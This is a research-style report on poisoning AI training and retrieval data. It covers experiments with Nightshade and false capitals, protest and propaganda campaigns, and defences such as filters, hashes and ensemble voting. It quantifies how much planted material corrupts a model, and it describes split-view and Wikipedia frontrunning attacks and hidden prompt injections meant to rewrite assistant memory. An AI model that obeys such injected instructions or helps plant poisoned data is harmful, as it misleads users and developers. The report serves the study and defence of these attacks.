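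So about 22 false images for every 100 true ones were enough to spoil most of the output. The simple formula above would predict a much weaker effect, since the false images made up only about 18% of the total. Shan and colleagues suggest that this happens because ordinary pictures of dogs vary widely and their captions often mention other things, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. A set of pictures that all push the model in the same direction therefore has an influence out of proportion to its size. A few speedrunners repeating one false route might similarly have an advantage over real guides that disagree about details, but nobody has shown that text behaves this way.

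The Nightshade images were much more potent than the mislabelled ones, and around 100 were typically enough to corrupt a concept. Shan and colleagues added more true images of a concept and measured how many poisoned images they needed for a success rate above 90%. The number rose linearly, averaging 2% of the related true images. At that rate, an attacker would need four poisoned images for a concept with 200 true images and 4,000 for one with 200,000.

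The 2% figure should not carry over to text. Nightshade works by computing subtle changes to a picture, and a false sentence in a game guide has no obvious equivalent. The linear relationship between the number of clean images and the amount of poison needed is more relevant. It contrasts with the backdoor results, where extra clean text hardly mattered, and supports the idea that well-covered subjects are harder to corrupt. Shan and colleagues also compared 15 concepts and found that attacks worked better on those with fewer related images.

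Timing also made a large difference. When the researchers updated existing models with new images, 750 mislabelled ones were enough for the attack to succeed 85% of the time, even though those models had already trained on an average of 986,000 images related to each concept. The update contained only 100,000 ordinary images. If dogs were as common among them as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 had captions that mentioned a dog. The update therefore included few correct examples to counter the poison, and earlier training gave the models only limited protection. The damage was fairly durable. A model poisoned with 500 Nightshade images still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

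Attacks on one concept also damaged related ones. After the researchers poisoned "dog", the model had trouble with "puppy" and "husky". In their tests, 100 poisoned images made the model fail 85% of the time on the targeted concept, 76% on its closest neighbours and 22% on more distantly related ones. It failed 5% of the time on unrelated concepts, no more often than an unpoisoned model. When they poisoned 250 concepts at once with 100 images each, the whole model deteriorated. The average score for how well its pictures matched their descriptions fell from 0.33 to 0.24, where random noise scores 0.20.

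If language models behave similarly, corrupting the training data about one game might also harm answers about its sequels or about games in general. More users would then see errors, but the model's developer would also find the damage harder to ignore.

### False facts in later training

Pretraining a language model from scratch is expensive, so most researchers who plant false facts start with a finished model and train it further. Churina and colleagues, whose models lost specific facts in this way, wrote true and false versions of each fact. They varied the false share of the training text, using values such as 10%, 50%, 90% and 100%, and measured which version the model favored.

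Their design separates the effect of the false share from the effect of the total amount of training, which the experiments on 0.1% or 0.001% of a corpus do not. But it differs from web poisoning in an important way, because the additional training text consisted entirely of statements about the chosen facts. On the web, a false page about *Dark Souls* is one among billions of pages, most of them about other things.

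In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (October 2026), Tian and Rizoiu trained existing models on false statements about capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained copies of the same models in the same way on the true capitals. After 500 false statements per country, two small models from the Qwen family each preferred the false capital in 18 of 33 tests. After 1,000, both preferred it every time.

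Even where the true capital still led after 500 statements, its lead was often narrow. In the smaller Qwen model, the average split in these cases went from overwhelmingly favoring the truth to roughly 54 to 46. A poisoning campaign can therefore be close to succeeding while the model still answers correctly, and a little more false material may then change the answer.

Across eight models with up to 48 billion parameters, 1,000 statements made the false capital the preferred answer in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests. The models had surely encountered the true capitals many times in pretraining, but as with the image generators, recent training could override a large amount of earlier true material. In one version, Tian and Rizoiu put the false statements alongside true ones, and the model still began its answer with the false capital on 121 of 165 prompts. After further training on text that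 left out those countries, the number rose to 146. This result is less hopeful for developers than the fading backdoors, and it suggests that clean text on other subjects may do little to remove a false belief.

A poisoner on the open web cannot make a model train on false pages last. The crawler collects those pages along with everything else it finds, and the developer decides when the model trains on them. The experiments with later training are most relevant when a developer updates a model with new web text that includes many false pages about a topic and few true ones. That could happen with an old game that few people still write about.

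The poisoned models' preference for a false answer to a direct question also only partly carried over to a task that required using it. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game in which the model answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. A fixed program then used the answers to pick a city from a set of eight, and it could correct any single wrong answer. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with the poisoned models than with models trained on true capitals. The poisoned models also made more mistakes of other kinds. With Gemma-2-9B, the program picked the right capital 61.7% of the time after poisoning, compared with 88.1% after truthful training.

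Direct questions matter most for the Hacker News argument, because a player usually asks a chatbot for a route and reads the answer. But if the player asks it to plan an entire run, the plan may omit the false shortcut or go wrong in a way nobody intended.

Tian and Rizoiu also tested real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on 100 passages from the false posts, which made up 1.76% of the text in that round of training. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson. The model asserted that arson arrests had occurred in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training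 on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. The others kept the story but changed the number, in one case to 13. When the researchers asked directly for the number of charges, the model gave 183 in 22 of 48 replies early in training but in only 3 of 48 by the end, although its answers were still wrong. A general story therefore seems easier to plant than an exact detail. If a poisoner targets a small fact, such as a minor character's birthday, the model may forget the false birthday and make up another one. That would still achieve the poisoner's goal if the goal is only for users to see errors.

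In these experiments, one model scored 4.39 percentage points lower on a broad test of academic knowledge after learning the false capitals. A copy that had learned the true capitals scored only 0.31 points higher than the poisoned model, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, so most of the decline came from the extra training itself. Comparing a poisoned model only with the original can therefore exaggerate how much the falsehoods harm its wider knowledge.

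### From planted pages to training documents

All of these figures count documents that the developer trained on. A poisoner would have to publish more, because some pages will never reach the training corpus. In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) criticize poisoning research for often assuming access to the training data without justifying it. They point out that developers keep much of their data private and clean what they collect from the web. If crawlers and filters let through one planted page in ten, a poisoner who needs 250 documents in the corpus has to publish 2,500. The real proportion will depend on the site and the developer, which is why Graf and colleagues set out to estimate it for web comments.

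Anthropic makes a similar point about its own result. It argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting material into a training corpus, and that knowing exactly how many documents they need helps them less than one might think. An attacker who could guarantee that a single web page was included could make that page longer.

He and colleagues also argue that later stages of training, which attackers don't control, can dilute poison from earlier ones. This is a reasonable concern, but most of their examples involve poison added during post-training. The false comparisons that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining data survived post-training, though in models much smaller than today's leading ones.

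Researchers could settle the question for text by pretraining the same language model several times, keeping the number of false documents about a topic fixed while varying the number of true ones. The image experiments come closest to this. If text followed the ratio for mislabelled pictures, corrupting a topic with 200 true documents would take about 44 false ones, and corrupting a topic with 200,000 would take about 44,000. A small community of speedrunners could write 44 false documents, but they would have to automate the work to produce 44,000.

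A poisoner who corrupts many small details so that more people notice needs many false documents, even on thinly covered topics. At 50 per detail, corrupting 1,000 details would take 50,000 documents in the training corpus and more than that on the web.

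## Who has planted false material, and what came of it

Protesters, Russian propagandists, journalists and marketers have all tried to make chatbots repeat false or self-serving claims, and several have succeeded. Where the evidence is clear, the chatbot found the planted material by searching the web. There is much less evidence that anyone has corrupted a released model through its training.

### Poison Fountain

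Poison Fountain, the best-known protest project, automates the writing of poisoned data, but it doesn't follow the Hacker News advice about unimportant topics. It launched in January 2026 with a statement that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, an insider told the technology news site The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies.

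Website owners take part in Poison Fountain by hiding links to its poisoned text in their pages or by forwarding crawlers' requests to it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), which examined several anti-AI tools, found that the project generates new text for every request. The text resembles technical documentation and source code, but the code contains logic errors. For example, a program might look correct and run without error messages, yet skip the last item in every list. The project is intended to make models trained on enough of this text less capable.

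The organisers want to serve crawlers one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 250 billion tokens, nearly as many as the largest model in the 250-document experiments processed during training. However, the target measures what the project sends out, which may be far more than any developer keeps. A terabyte of text is easy to generate, but it is also easy for a developer to discard if they recognise the source.

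The 250-document result also gives little reason to expect Poison Fountain to work, because buggy code has no rare trigger and must compete with all the correct code on the web. Programming is also one of the most profitable uses of AI, so developers have good reason to filter the code they train on and test the code their models write. Poison Fountain is therefore a poor test of kibwen's argument, which depends on developers not caring.

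A protester who doesn't own a website could try posting in the comment sections of other people's sites. Graf and colleagues checked 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training, and detected comments on 3.4% of them. The archive is very large, so even this small share amounts to many places to post. The 3.4% figure doesn't account for comments that moderators delete or the developer's own filters remove.

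### Traps for crawlers

Other protesters set traps for crawlers that ignore requests to stay away. One such trap, Nepenthes, leads a crawler through an endless series of slow-loading linked pages, mainly to waste its time and computing power. It fills the pages with text from a Markov generator, a simple program that chooses each word based on which words tend to follow the previous few in a sample of writing. A phrase may sound natural, but the page as a whole makes no sense.

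iocaine, which its documentation calls "the deadliest poison known to AI", is more aggressive. The website's owner sets up a program that sends ordinary visitors to the real pages and suspected AI crawlers to generated garbage. It doesn't try to slow the crawlers down.

Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, uses a gentler method. It has an AI model write decoy pages in advance, but bases them on real scientific facts because it doesn't want to add to misinformation online. A crawler that copies these pages collects accurate text unrelated to the site it was trying to copy.

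None of these traps is topic poisoning. Cloudflare intends its pages to be true, and a Markov generator's output is too incoherent to teach a model that a particular shortcut exists in *Dark Souls*. A speedrunning community that wanted to put a false route on its trap pages would have to write the route first.

The traps do attract crawlers. At a meeting of internet engineers in July 2026, Silvers described an experiment in deliberately attracting bots and counted the requests from AI crawlers (*Feeding the Crawlers*, 2026). Such counts show that crawlers fetched the pages, but developers may still have deleted them before training. The United Nations University has suggested that gibberish from traps could degrade training datasets and potentially cause "model collapse", a progressive deterioration in models that train on machine-generated text. Its overview of the traps did not measure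 any such damage.

Outsiders cannot easily find out what happens to a page after a crawler fetches it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* searched Common Crawl's public index for pages that the tools had served, but companies that run commercial crawlers publish no equivalent record of what they fetch or store. Finding a page in Common Crawl would show only that it was available for training. No published test appears to have traced a fault in a released model to Poison Fountain or a crawler trap.

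The tools also make it easy to train a detector, as vidarh suggested, because a developer could assemble samples of their output. *Anti-AI in the Wild* assembled 2,000 samples from iocaine and 2,000 from each of two versions of Nepenthes.

### The rabies hoax

The members of r/poisonai, a Reddit community that began in January 2026, plant ordinary false statements, which is much closer to topic poisoning. They have claimed that blue whales are orange and that watering a brick can make a house grow. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* quotes a post claiming that the video game *GTA VI* had sold out and that nobody could buy it until a second release in 2030. By late June the community had about 45,000 members.

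Their best-known success concerned a much more important subject. Members posted dozens of messages claiming that US Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies on 5 June 2026. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) quotes a longer version, in which Vance had bitten President Trump, who died two days later. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had supposedly told Trump that the bite would give him superpowers.

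A website called WKNA49 then published the story as news. When people asked DuckDuckGo about it, the search engine's AI feature, Search Assist, answered that Trump and Vance were dead. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. The ABC report was about a real case of rabies in Ohio and mentioned neither man, according to *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit* in the Romanian newspaper Gândul. The AI assistant in the Brave browser also repeated the hoax.

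The DuckDuckGo hoax was retrieval manipulation. The false answer appeared less than three weeks after the invented deaths, and it cited a planted page. Dellinger (2026) points out in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo relies on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The hoaxers could change DuckDuckGo's answers without getting anything into those companies' training data.

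DuckDuckGo said that Search Assist had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and promised changes to make a repeat less likely. Brave replied that search engines and AI systems were not oracles of truth, that users should check the sources, and that results could temporarily reflect a fabricated story until the context became clear. Reddit told Gray that it was using AI to find coordinated fake behaviour and had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments across the whole site. The community was evidently still open in August, when Gray put its following at 46,000.

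The false report of a president's death shows that poisoners can get help from strangers. Gândul described WKNA49 as a site that imitates a local newsroom, publishes automated content and has taken several stories directly from the Reddit jokes. WKNA49 gave the hoax a second source that looked more respectable than the first. A company will usually correct such an embarrassing error quickly, so the case doesn't show whether DuckDuckGo would have bothered to correct a claim about *GTA VI*.

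The hoax also fooled at least one person. In its report on the hoax, Tom's Guide called WKNA49 "an official news channel" and expressed concern that the channel had reported Trump's death as real. This is the problem vidarh raised about plain falsehoods.

### The Pravda network

Russian propagandists have worked on a larger scale. The Pravda network, a group of roughly 150 websites, publishes tens of thousands of articles a week repeating claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The sites have few readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, believes the network aims to dominate search results and influence AI models. John Mark Dougan, an American-born pro-Kremlin propagandist, described a similar plan at a Moscow meeting in January 2025, saying that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI."

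In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on false claims that the network had spread. Sadeghi (2025), who works for NewsGuard, reports in *AI and Data Voids* that the chatbots repeated the claims as fact a third of the time and often cited Pravda articles directly. One of her examples is Jepp Hansen, a fictional Danish pilot who Russian state media said was killed in a missile strike on Ukraine. Before the hoax, the name referred online to an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States, so almost nothing online contradicted the story. Several chatbots presented it as true.

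Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got very different results in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots from locations in Britain and Switzerland. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, usually with a warning that the information was unverified or disputed.

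Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that Pravda had promoted and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody who wanted to spread it. Two-thirds of the 450 answers were therefore responses to prompts that pushed the chatbot towards the falsehood.

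Suppose, to take invented numbers, that chatbots repeated a claim in 10% of answers to neutral questions and 45% of answers to each of the other two kinds. The overall rate would be

(10% + 45% + 45%) / 3 ≈ 33%.

A headline figure of one third would then be correct but would greatly overstate the risk to someone who asked a neutral question. The choice of subjects also matters. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for concentrating on obscure claims that few outlets apart from Pravda had covered, so a chatbot would have little else to retrieve.

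The two audits disagree mainly over how often chatbots endorsed the claims, and agree more closely on how often they used the network's pages. NewsGuard found direct links to Pravda articles in 56 of its 450 answers, or about 12%, compared with 8% in the Harvard study. Neither group used a representative sample of real questions, so neither figure measures how often ordinary users encounter Russian disinformation. NewsGuard also sells a product that helps AI companies block false claims, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. Alyukov and colleagues tested too few prompts to rule out serious problems on particular subjects.

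Both explanations involve data voids. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cite Pravda when they lack better sources, and found little evidence that Russia had successfully "groomed" the models. Sadeghi considers flooding the web a deliberate and effective attack, but she too observes that it works best on thinly covered subjects. When NewsGuard asked about the Russian massacre of civilians in Bucha, which journalists around the world had documented, every chatbot but China's DeepSeek gave a correct account. Tests by *The Times* and a Nordic research group found chatbots particularly likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Reliable coverage in those languages is relatively sparse, so a network that publishes in many languages can fill the gaps with little effort.

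The links to Pravda articles suggest retrieval, but they don't rule out an effect on training, because a model could have learned a claim beforehand and then found a page to support it. When NewsGuard repeated its tests in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories and cited other Russian propaganda. Sadeghi concludes that the spread of a story across the web is more of a problem than any one source. Retrieval alone could explain why the chatbots kept repeating the stories, since blocking one copy of a story leaves the others available to search. Researchers could distinguish the effects of retrieval and training by asking the same models the same questions with web search switched off.

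### Hot dogs and other demonstrations

Some people plant false material only to show how easy it is. In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He based the ranking on an invented championship in South Dakota and put himself first. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI answers at the top of Google's search results were repeating his claims, though Anthropic's Claude was not. The chatbots sometimes suggested that the article might be a joke, so Germain added that it was "not satire". For a while afterward, they seemed to treat it more seriously.

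The security blog Schneier on Security reposted part of his account as *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), but the title is misleading. The chatbots repeated the article far too soon to have learned it in training, so the test demonstrates retrieval manipulation. It doesn't show whether the article later entered any training corpus.

Germain had chosen a data void, competitive hot-dog eating among technology journalists. Nobody else had written about it, so one page was enough. Nobody was likely to ask about it either before he told BBC readers what he had done.

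Publicity about Germain's test soon supplied the accurate information that had been missing. On 25 February a reader of Schneier on Security posted an answer from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which still called Germain the "reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion" but explained that he had made up the championship to test AI. Grok had retrieved the news coverage, including the blog itself. One answer from a different chatbot doesn't prove that all of them had improved, but publicity could plausibly have this effect, which is a problem for protesters. They need people to hear about an error if it is to damage trust, but every article that reports the error gives chatbots an accurate source to retrieve, so their answers can improve without developers repairing anything.

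In February, Google's search summaries made a similar mistake, describing Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath as a cat who wears a top hat, speaks Cantonese and likes sweets, according to the Polish blog post *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026). Wilkowski accepts that this is a fairly easy way to expose the limits of AI systems but doubts that such tricks count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-written text.

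"Bixonimania", the made-up disease from the Hacker News thread, probably also spread through retrieval. Its inventor had planted fake preprints, so even a chatbot that prefers scholarly sources could have repeated it. None of these demonstrations gives a success rate, because people publish the tricks that work and we don't hear about the ones that failed.

### Companies that promote themselves

Marketers have tried to influence search engines for decades, and many now try to influence chatbots, which they call "AI engine optimisation" or "generative engine optimisation". Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University in Australia, told Gray that this works much like the Reddit campaigns and that "it might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective.

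Much of this work involves no false claims. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024), in *GEO*, tested ways of rewriting a web page so that AI search engines would use it more. Adding quotations, statistics and source references helped, and the best methods increased a page's visibility in the generated answers by up to 40%. The same techniques would presumably help a dishonest page, because they change how the page is written, not whether it is true.

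Germain's article on his hot-dog experiment included a more troubling commercial example. When he looked up reviews of a brand of cannabis gummies, Google's AI summary repeated the manufacturer's false claim that the product had no side effects. A small brand is another data void, and its manufacturer has a financial interest in filling it. Here too, the summary picked up the claim through retrieval.

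In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers report that companies hid instructions in website buttons that offer to summarise the page with an AI assistant. One such instruction was to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. The researchers found more than 50 of these prompts from 31 companies over two months. This is prompt injection aimed at the assistant's memory of one user, so it does not affect the model's training or anyone else's answers. Microsoft counted attempts and did not establish how often they changed a recommendation.

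The evidence that planted product claims can work through training comes from laboratory work in which Zhang and colleagues poisoned product comparisons. No company is known to have done this to a released model. Detecting it would be hard, because companies' favourable claims about themselves are common on the web, and a model that repeats them may have learned them from ordinary advertising.

Companies' aims also differ from ferguess_k's. A planted recommendation is worth money only if customers believe the chatbot, so a marketer gains from public trust in AI and loses if people notice the manipulation.

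### Corruption through training

None of these deliberate campaigns is a confirmed case of a low-value topic corrupted through training. Pravda is the most likely to have had some effect on training, since it has published in enormous quantities for years and developers have released many models in that time. But its subjects, such as the war in Ukraine, matter a great deal to governments and the press. Poison Fountain targets training directly, but it concerns a valuable subject and has no demonstrated effect. Germain's hot dog experiment concerned a topic of no commercial importance, but it worked through retrieval rather than training.

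The clearest example of nonsense about an obscure subject in released models is accidental. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" does not name a real scientific technique, and apparently arose when software digitised a 1950s paper and joined words from two neighbouring columns. It later appeared in papers by Iranian scientists, probably because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Snoswell and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology traced this history in a 2025 article for *The Conversation*.

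Snoswell and colleagues gave language models passages from the original papers and checked whether the models continued them with the meaningless phrase. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not, but GPT-3 consistently did. The mistake persisted in later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers thought Common Crawl was the most likely source, though they could not confirm it without access to the companies' training data.

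This supports two premises in the Hacker News argument. A very small amount of bad text seems to have been enough to corrupt an obscure point, and the error survived several generations of models from more than one company. The evidence is weaker than a deliberate test would provide, because completing a passage from a faulty paper is much easier than giving a false answer to an ordinary question. It also gives little support to the premise about visible errors, since only a specialist would recognise the phrase as nonsense, and some scientists had put it in their own papers.

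The r/poisonai posts may eventually allow a better test. Researchers could compare models whose training data ends before January 2026 with later models from the same companies, switching off web search and asking both about the community's less famous inventions. If the claim that watering a brick makes a house grow appeared only in the later models' answers, training would be the likely cause. The rabies story would be less useful because the later models will also have been trained on the many articles explaining that it was a hoax.

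## Keeping false material out of the training corpus

Developers throw away most of the text that crawlers collect, which may help explain why there is no confirmed case of a protest campaign corrupting a released model through its training. However, they designed most of their filters to remove spam, gibberish and badly written pages, so a fluent page that recommends a false shortcut in *Dark Souls* could pass them.

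### Filters for quality and duplicates

Most companies keep their filters secret, but the non-profit Allen Institute for AI has published the ones behind Dolma 3, the training corpus for its Olmo models. Graf and colleagues used these filters to estimate how often a planted comment would reach such a corpus. They took real pages from Common Crawl, replaced the existing comments with short planted questions and answers, and ran the pages through each filtering step. They posted nothing on live websites.

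| Step | What it removes | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Menus, advertisements and other material around the main text | 71.9% |
| Simple rules | Pages from blocked sites, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with too many symbols or repetitions | 28.8% |
| Language check | Pages that are probably not in English | 40.4% |
| Quality classifier | Pages that score too low for their subject | 47.1% |

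Each percentage is a share of the material that reached that step. A quality classifier is a small model that scores pages by their resemblance to examples of good writing, such as Wikipedia articles or educational texts. Since only 3.4% of pages had comments in the first place, the chance that a planted comment on a random page would reach the corpus was

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

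An attacker choosing pages at random would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 of them to get 250 documents into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, but hobbyists who did it as a protest would be running a spam operation. The estimate also depends on one set of filters, and the large AI companies may use stricter ones.

The filters removed most planted comments only because they removed most pages. After text extraction, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments passed the remaining steps, compared with 7.2% of the pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues found that replacing the original comments with planted ones had no significant effect on whether a page passed.

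Filters that remove true documents almost as often as false ones may help little if a model's answer depends on the share of documents that are false. Suppose a topic has 200 true documents and 50 false ones, and the filters keep 7.2% of the true documents and 5.5% of the false ones. On average, 14.4 true documents and 2.75 false ones would remain. The false share would fall only from 20% to 16%, and the model would have far fewer true documents to learn from. A well-written game guide would probably pass the filters more often than the average web page, but so would a well-written fake.

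Developers also remove duplicates, mainly to avoid wasting computing power on repeated text. In the experiment with comments, removing duplicate pages made no difference, presumably because two articles with the same comment under them are still different pages. The method should work better against a network such as Pravda if its sites republish the same articles. It can also hurt honest communities, because models learn obscure facts better when they encounter them repeatedly. If fans copy a good guide to five forums, a developer may keep only one copy.

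Poisoners often can't tell why an attempt failed. One participant in the Hacker News thread recalled that users of the forum had once invented a game to fool future models, and others supplied its name, Qwitzatteracht. When somebody asked a chatbot about it, the chatbot suggested they meant Kwisatz Haderach, a term from the novel *Dune*. Crawlers may have missed the comments, a filter may have removed them, or there may have been too few for a model to learn from.

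Post-training may remove some of the effect of poison that passes the filters. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than an unpoisoned model did. After both were post-trained on clean data, the gap was 2.6 points. For the smallest model, the gap fell less, from 18.6 points to 7.4. These results are more encouraging for developers than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose planted comparisons survived post-training, but even the largest model Graf and colleagues tested is tiny by commercial standards.

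### Judging a page by its source

Quality filters don't check whether a page is true, so a developer can consider where it came from instead. Graf and colleagues propose separating readers' comments from the main text and filtering them more strictly, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. They also suggest comparing copies of a page from successive crawls and flagging comments that appeared between them. Website owners could help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post and deleting repetitive comments, though this would shift the work from the developer to them. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

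In a subject such as speedrunning, players work out routes on forums and in comment sections. A developer who excludes those pages because they distrust ordinary users loses much of the genuine material along with the fakes.

A safer option is to pay publishers for books, newspapers and other edited collections. Outsiders can't simply add pages to these, and editors will already have caught some of the mistakes. But licences cost money, and commercial publishers have little reason to print a guide to a shortcut that a few hundred people use.

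Developers can also fall back on text from before the poisoning began, as ferguess_k admitted. Common Crawl keeps its earlier crawls, and a crawl from 2022 cannot contain a hoax that r/poisonai invented in 2026. But that crawl also contains nothing about a game released in 2026. Older text can also contain errors. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" seems to have started with a faulty scan of a paper from the 1950s.

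The most direct check is to compare a page's claims with a trusted reference. Alber and colleagues checked models' medical answers against a knowledge graph, and a developer could check pages the same way before training. However, obscure topics would seldom have a reliable reference.

### Pages that change after somebody has checked them

Even a carefully chosen source can change before a developer downloads it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker could exploit this in two kinds of public dataset.

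Many image datasets consist of captions and links, because storing and distributing billions of pictures would be expensive and raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. By then some owners have let their domain names expire, and anyone can buy those names and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address.

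"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examined ten datasets and estimated that $60 worth of expired domain names would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. The researchers bought six expired domain names from each dataset and counted the requests they received, without supplying any images, to find out whether anyone still downloaded the images. They identified more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack and found none.

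In a private simulation, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, and trained an image-recognition model on the altered dataset. The attack made the model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time. Like the 250-document backdoors, it achieved a narrow goal by changing a tiny share of the corpus.

The other attack targets Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but dataset builders rely on snapshots, copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia makes at regular intervals. If someone alters an article just before a snapshot, the false version remains in that copy even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues called this frontrunning. They estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way because the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, and Zhang and colleagues later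 relied on that figure. The estimate doesn't account for limits on editing speed or bans on vandals, so a real attacker would probably have managed much less.

Smaller Wikipedia editions were often more exposed. Of the 35 other languages the researchers analysed, 22 had editions that were easier to poison than the English one. The median estimate was 8.2% of articles and the highest was 25.3%. Developers also tend to depend more on Wikipedia in these languages.

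#### Integrity checks

To prevent split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues recommended that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that in practice changes if the file changes at all. The person downloading the dataset recomputes each hash and discards any image whose hash doesn't match the published one.

By the time the researchers revised their paper in 2024, six of the ten datasets had adopted the recommendation to include hashes. All six came from Google, where several of the researchers worked, or the German non-profit LAION. Three newer datasets, released after the first version of the paper, still had no hashes.

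Publishing hashes helps only if people check them. Two older collections of celebrity faces already included hashes, but only one of the six popular download programs the researchers examined for each collection verified them. The researchers therefore added an optional check to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the requests they had recorded.

Strict checking also throws away a lot of harmless material. Of the 3.3 million images in a Google dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Website owners often resize, crop or re-encode pictures, which changes the hash. A developer who insisted on exact matches would have lost 1.8 million images, the great majority of them presumably harmless.

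A developer can use a hash to check that a file has not changed since the maintainer recorded the hash. The check does not detect false material that was already in the file, so a guide to *Dark Souls* that was false from the start would still pass.

#### Delayed and randomised snapshots

Carlini and colleagues suggested two ways to protect Wikipedia's snapshots. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't tell when to edit. They put the average time to detect vandalism at 2.5 hours. If the copying took 24 hours, a single malicious edit at an arbitrary time would have a chance of about

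1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of missing the snapshot.

The other remedy is to hold each copy back until trusted editors have reviewed it and their corrections have been applied. On English Wikipedia, volunteers undid about half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Waiting a day would therefore cut the share that remained from about 50% to 10%, though the copy would be slightly older. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not report that they adopted either remedy.

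Both remedies depend on somebody noticing the false edit. Carlini and colleagues warn that the remedies give less protection to articles with little activity and languages with few moderators. A one-day delay would not have helped Scots Wikipedia, where bad articles stayed up for years.

False material is even harder to keep out of data scraped from the open web. Common Crawl has no trusted original of each page to compare with later versions, and no editors who review changes. Carlini and colleagues offered defences for particular datasets but left the general problem to future research.

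### Training separate models and taking a vote

*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* describes defences that reduce the influence of poisoned examples during training without requiring the developer to identify false material. A few of these, which researchers call certified defences, come with a mathematical guarantee.

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided a training set into separate parts, trained one model on each, and used the answer most models chose. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based on its content, so adding or removing one example changes only one part and can change only one model's vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection covers attacks without a trigger as well as backdoors, so in principle it applies to topic poisoning.

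Suppose 25 models vote on whether a certain shortcut exists, and "no" wins by 19 votes to 6. In the worst case, one added document turns one "no" into a "yes", which reduces the lead of 13 by two. Six added documents could bring the result to 13 against 12, and "no" would still win. A seventh could reverse it. In general, a lead of *m* votes is safe against *k* changed documents if

*m* ≥ 2*k* + 1.

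The developer doesn't need to know which documents are false, or whether any are. The guarantee is only that a few false documents did not decide the answer. If most of the honest guides are wrong, the models will vote for the wrong route with high confidence.

Guarding against six documents is not much use when a small community could write 50. Guarding against 50 would take a lead of 101 votes, so the developer would need at least 101 models, all in agreement. If the web contained 200 true documents about the shortcut, each model would receive about two. Kandpal and colleagues found that models often get a fact wrong even with ten relevant documents, so models with two would probably disagree, and the vote would fall short of the required lead.

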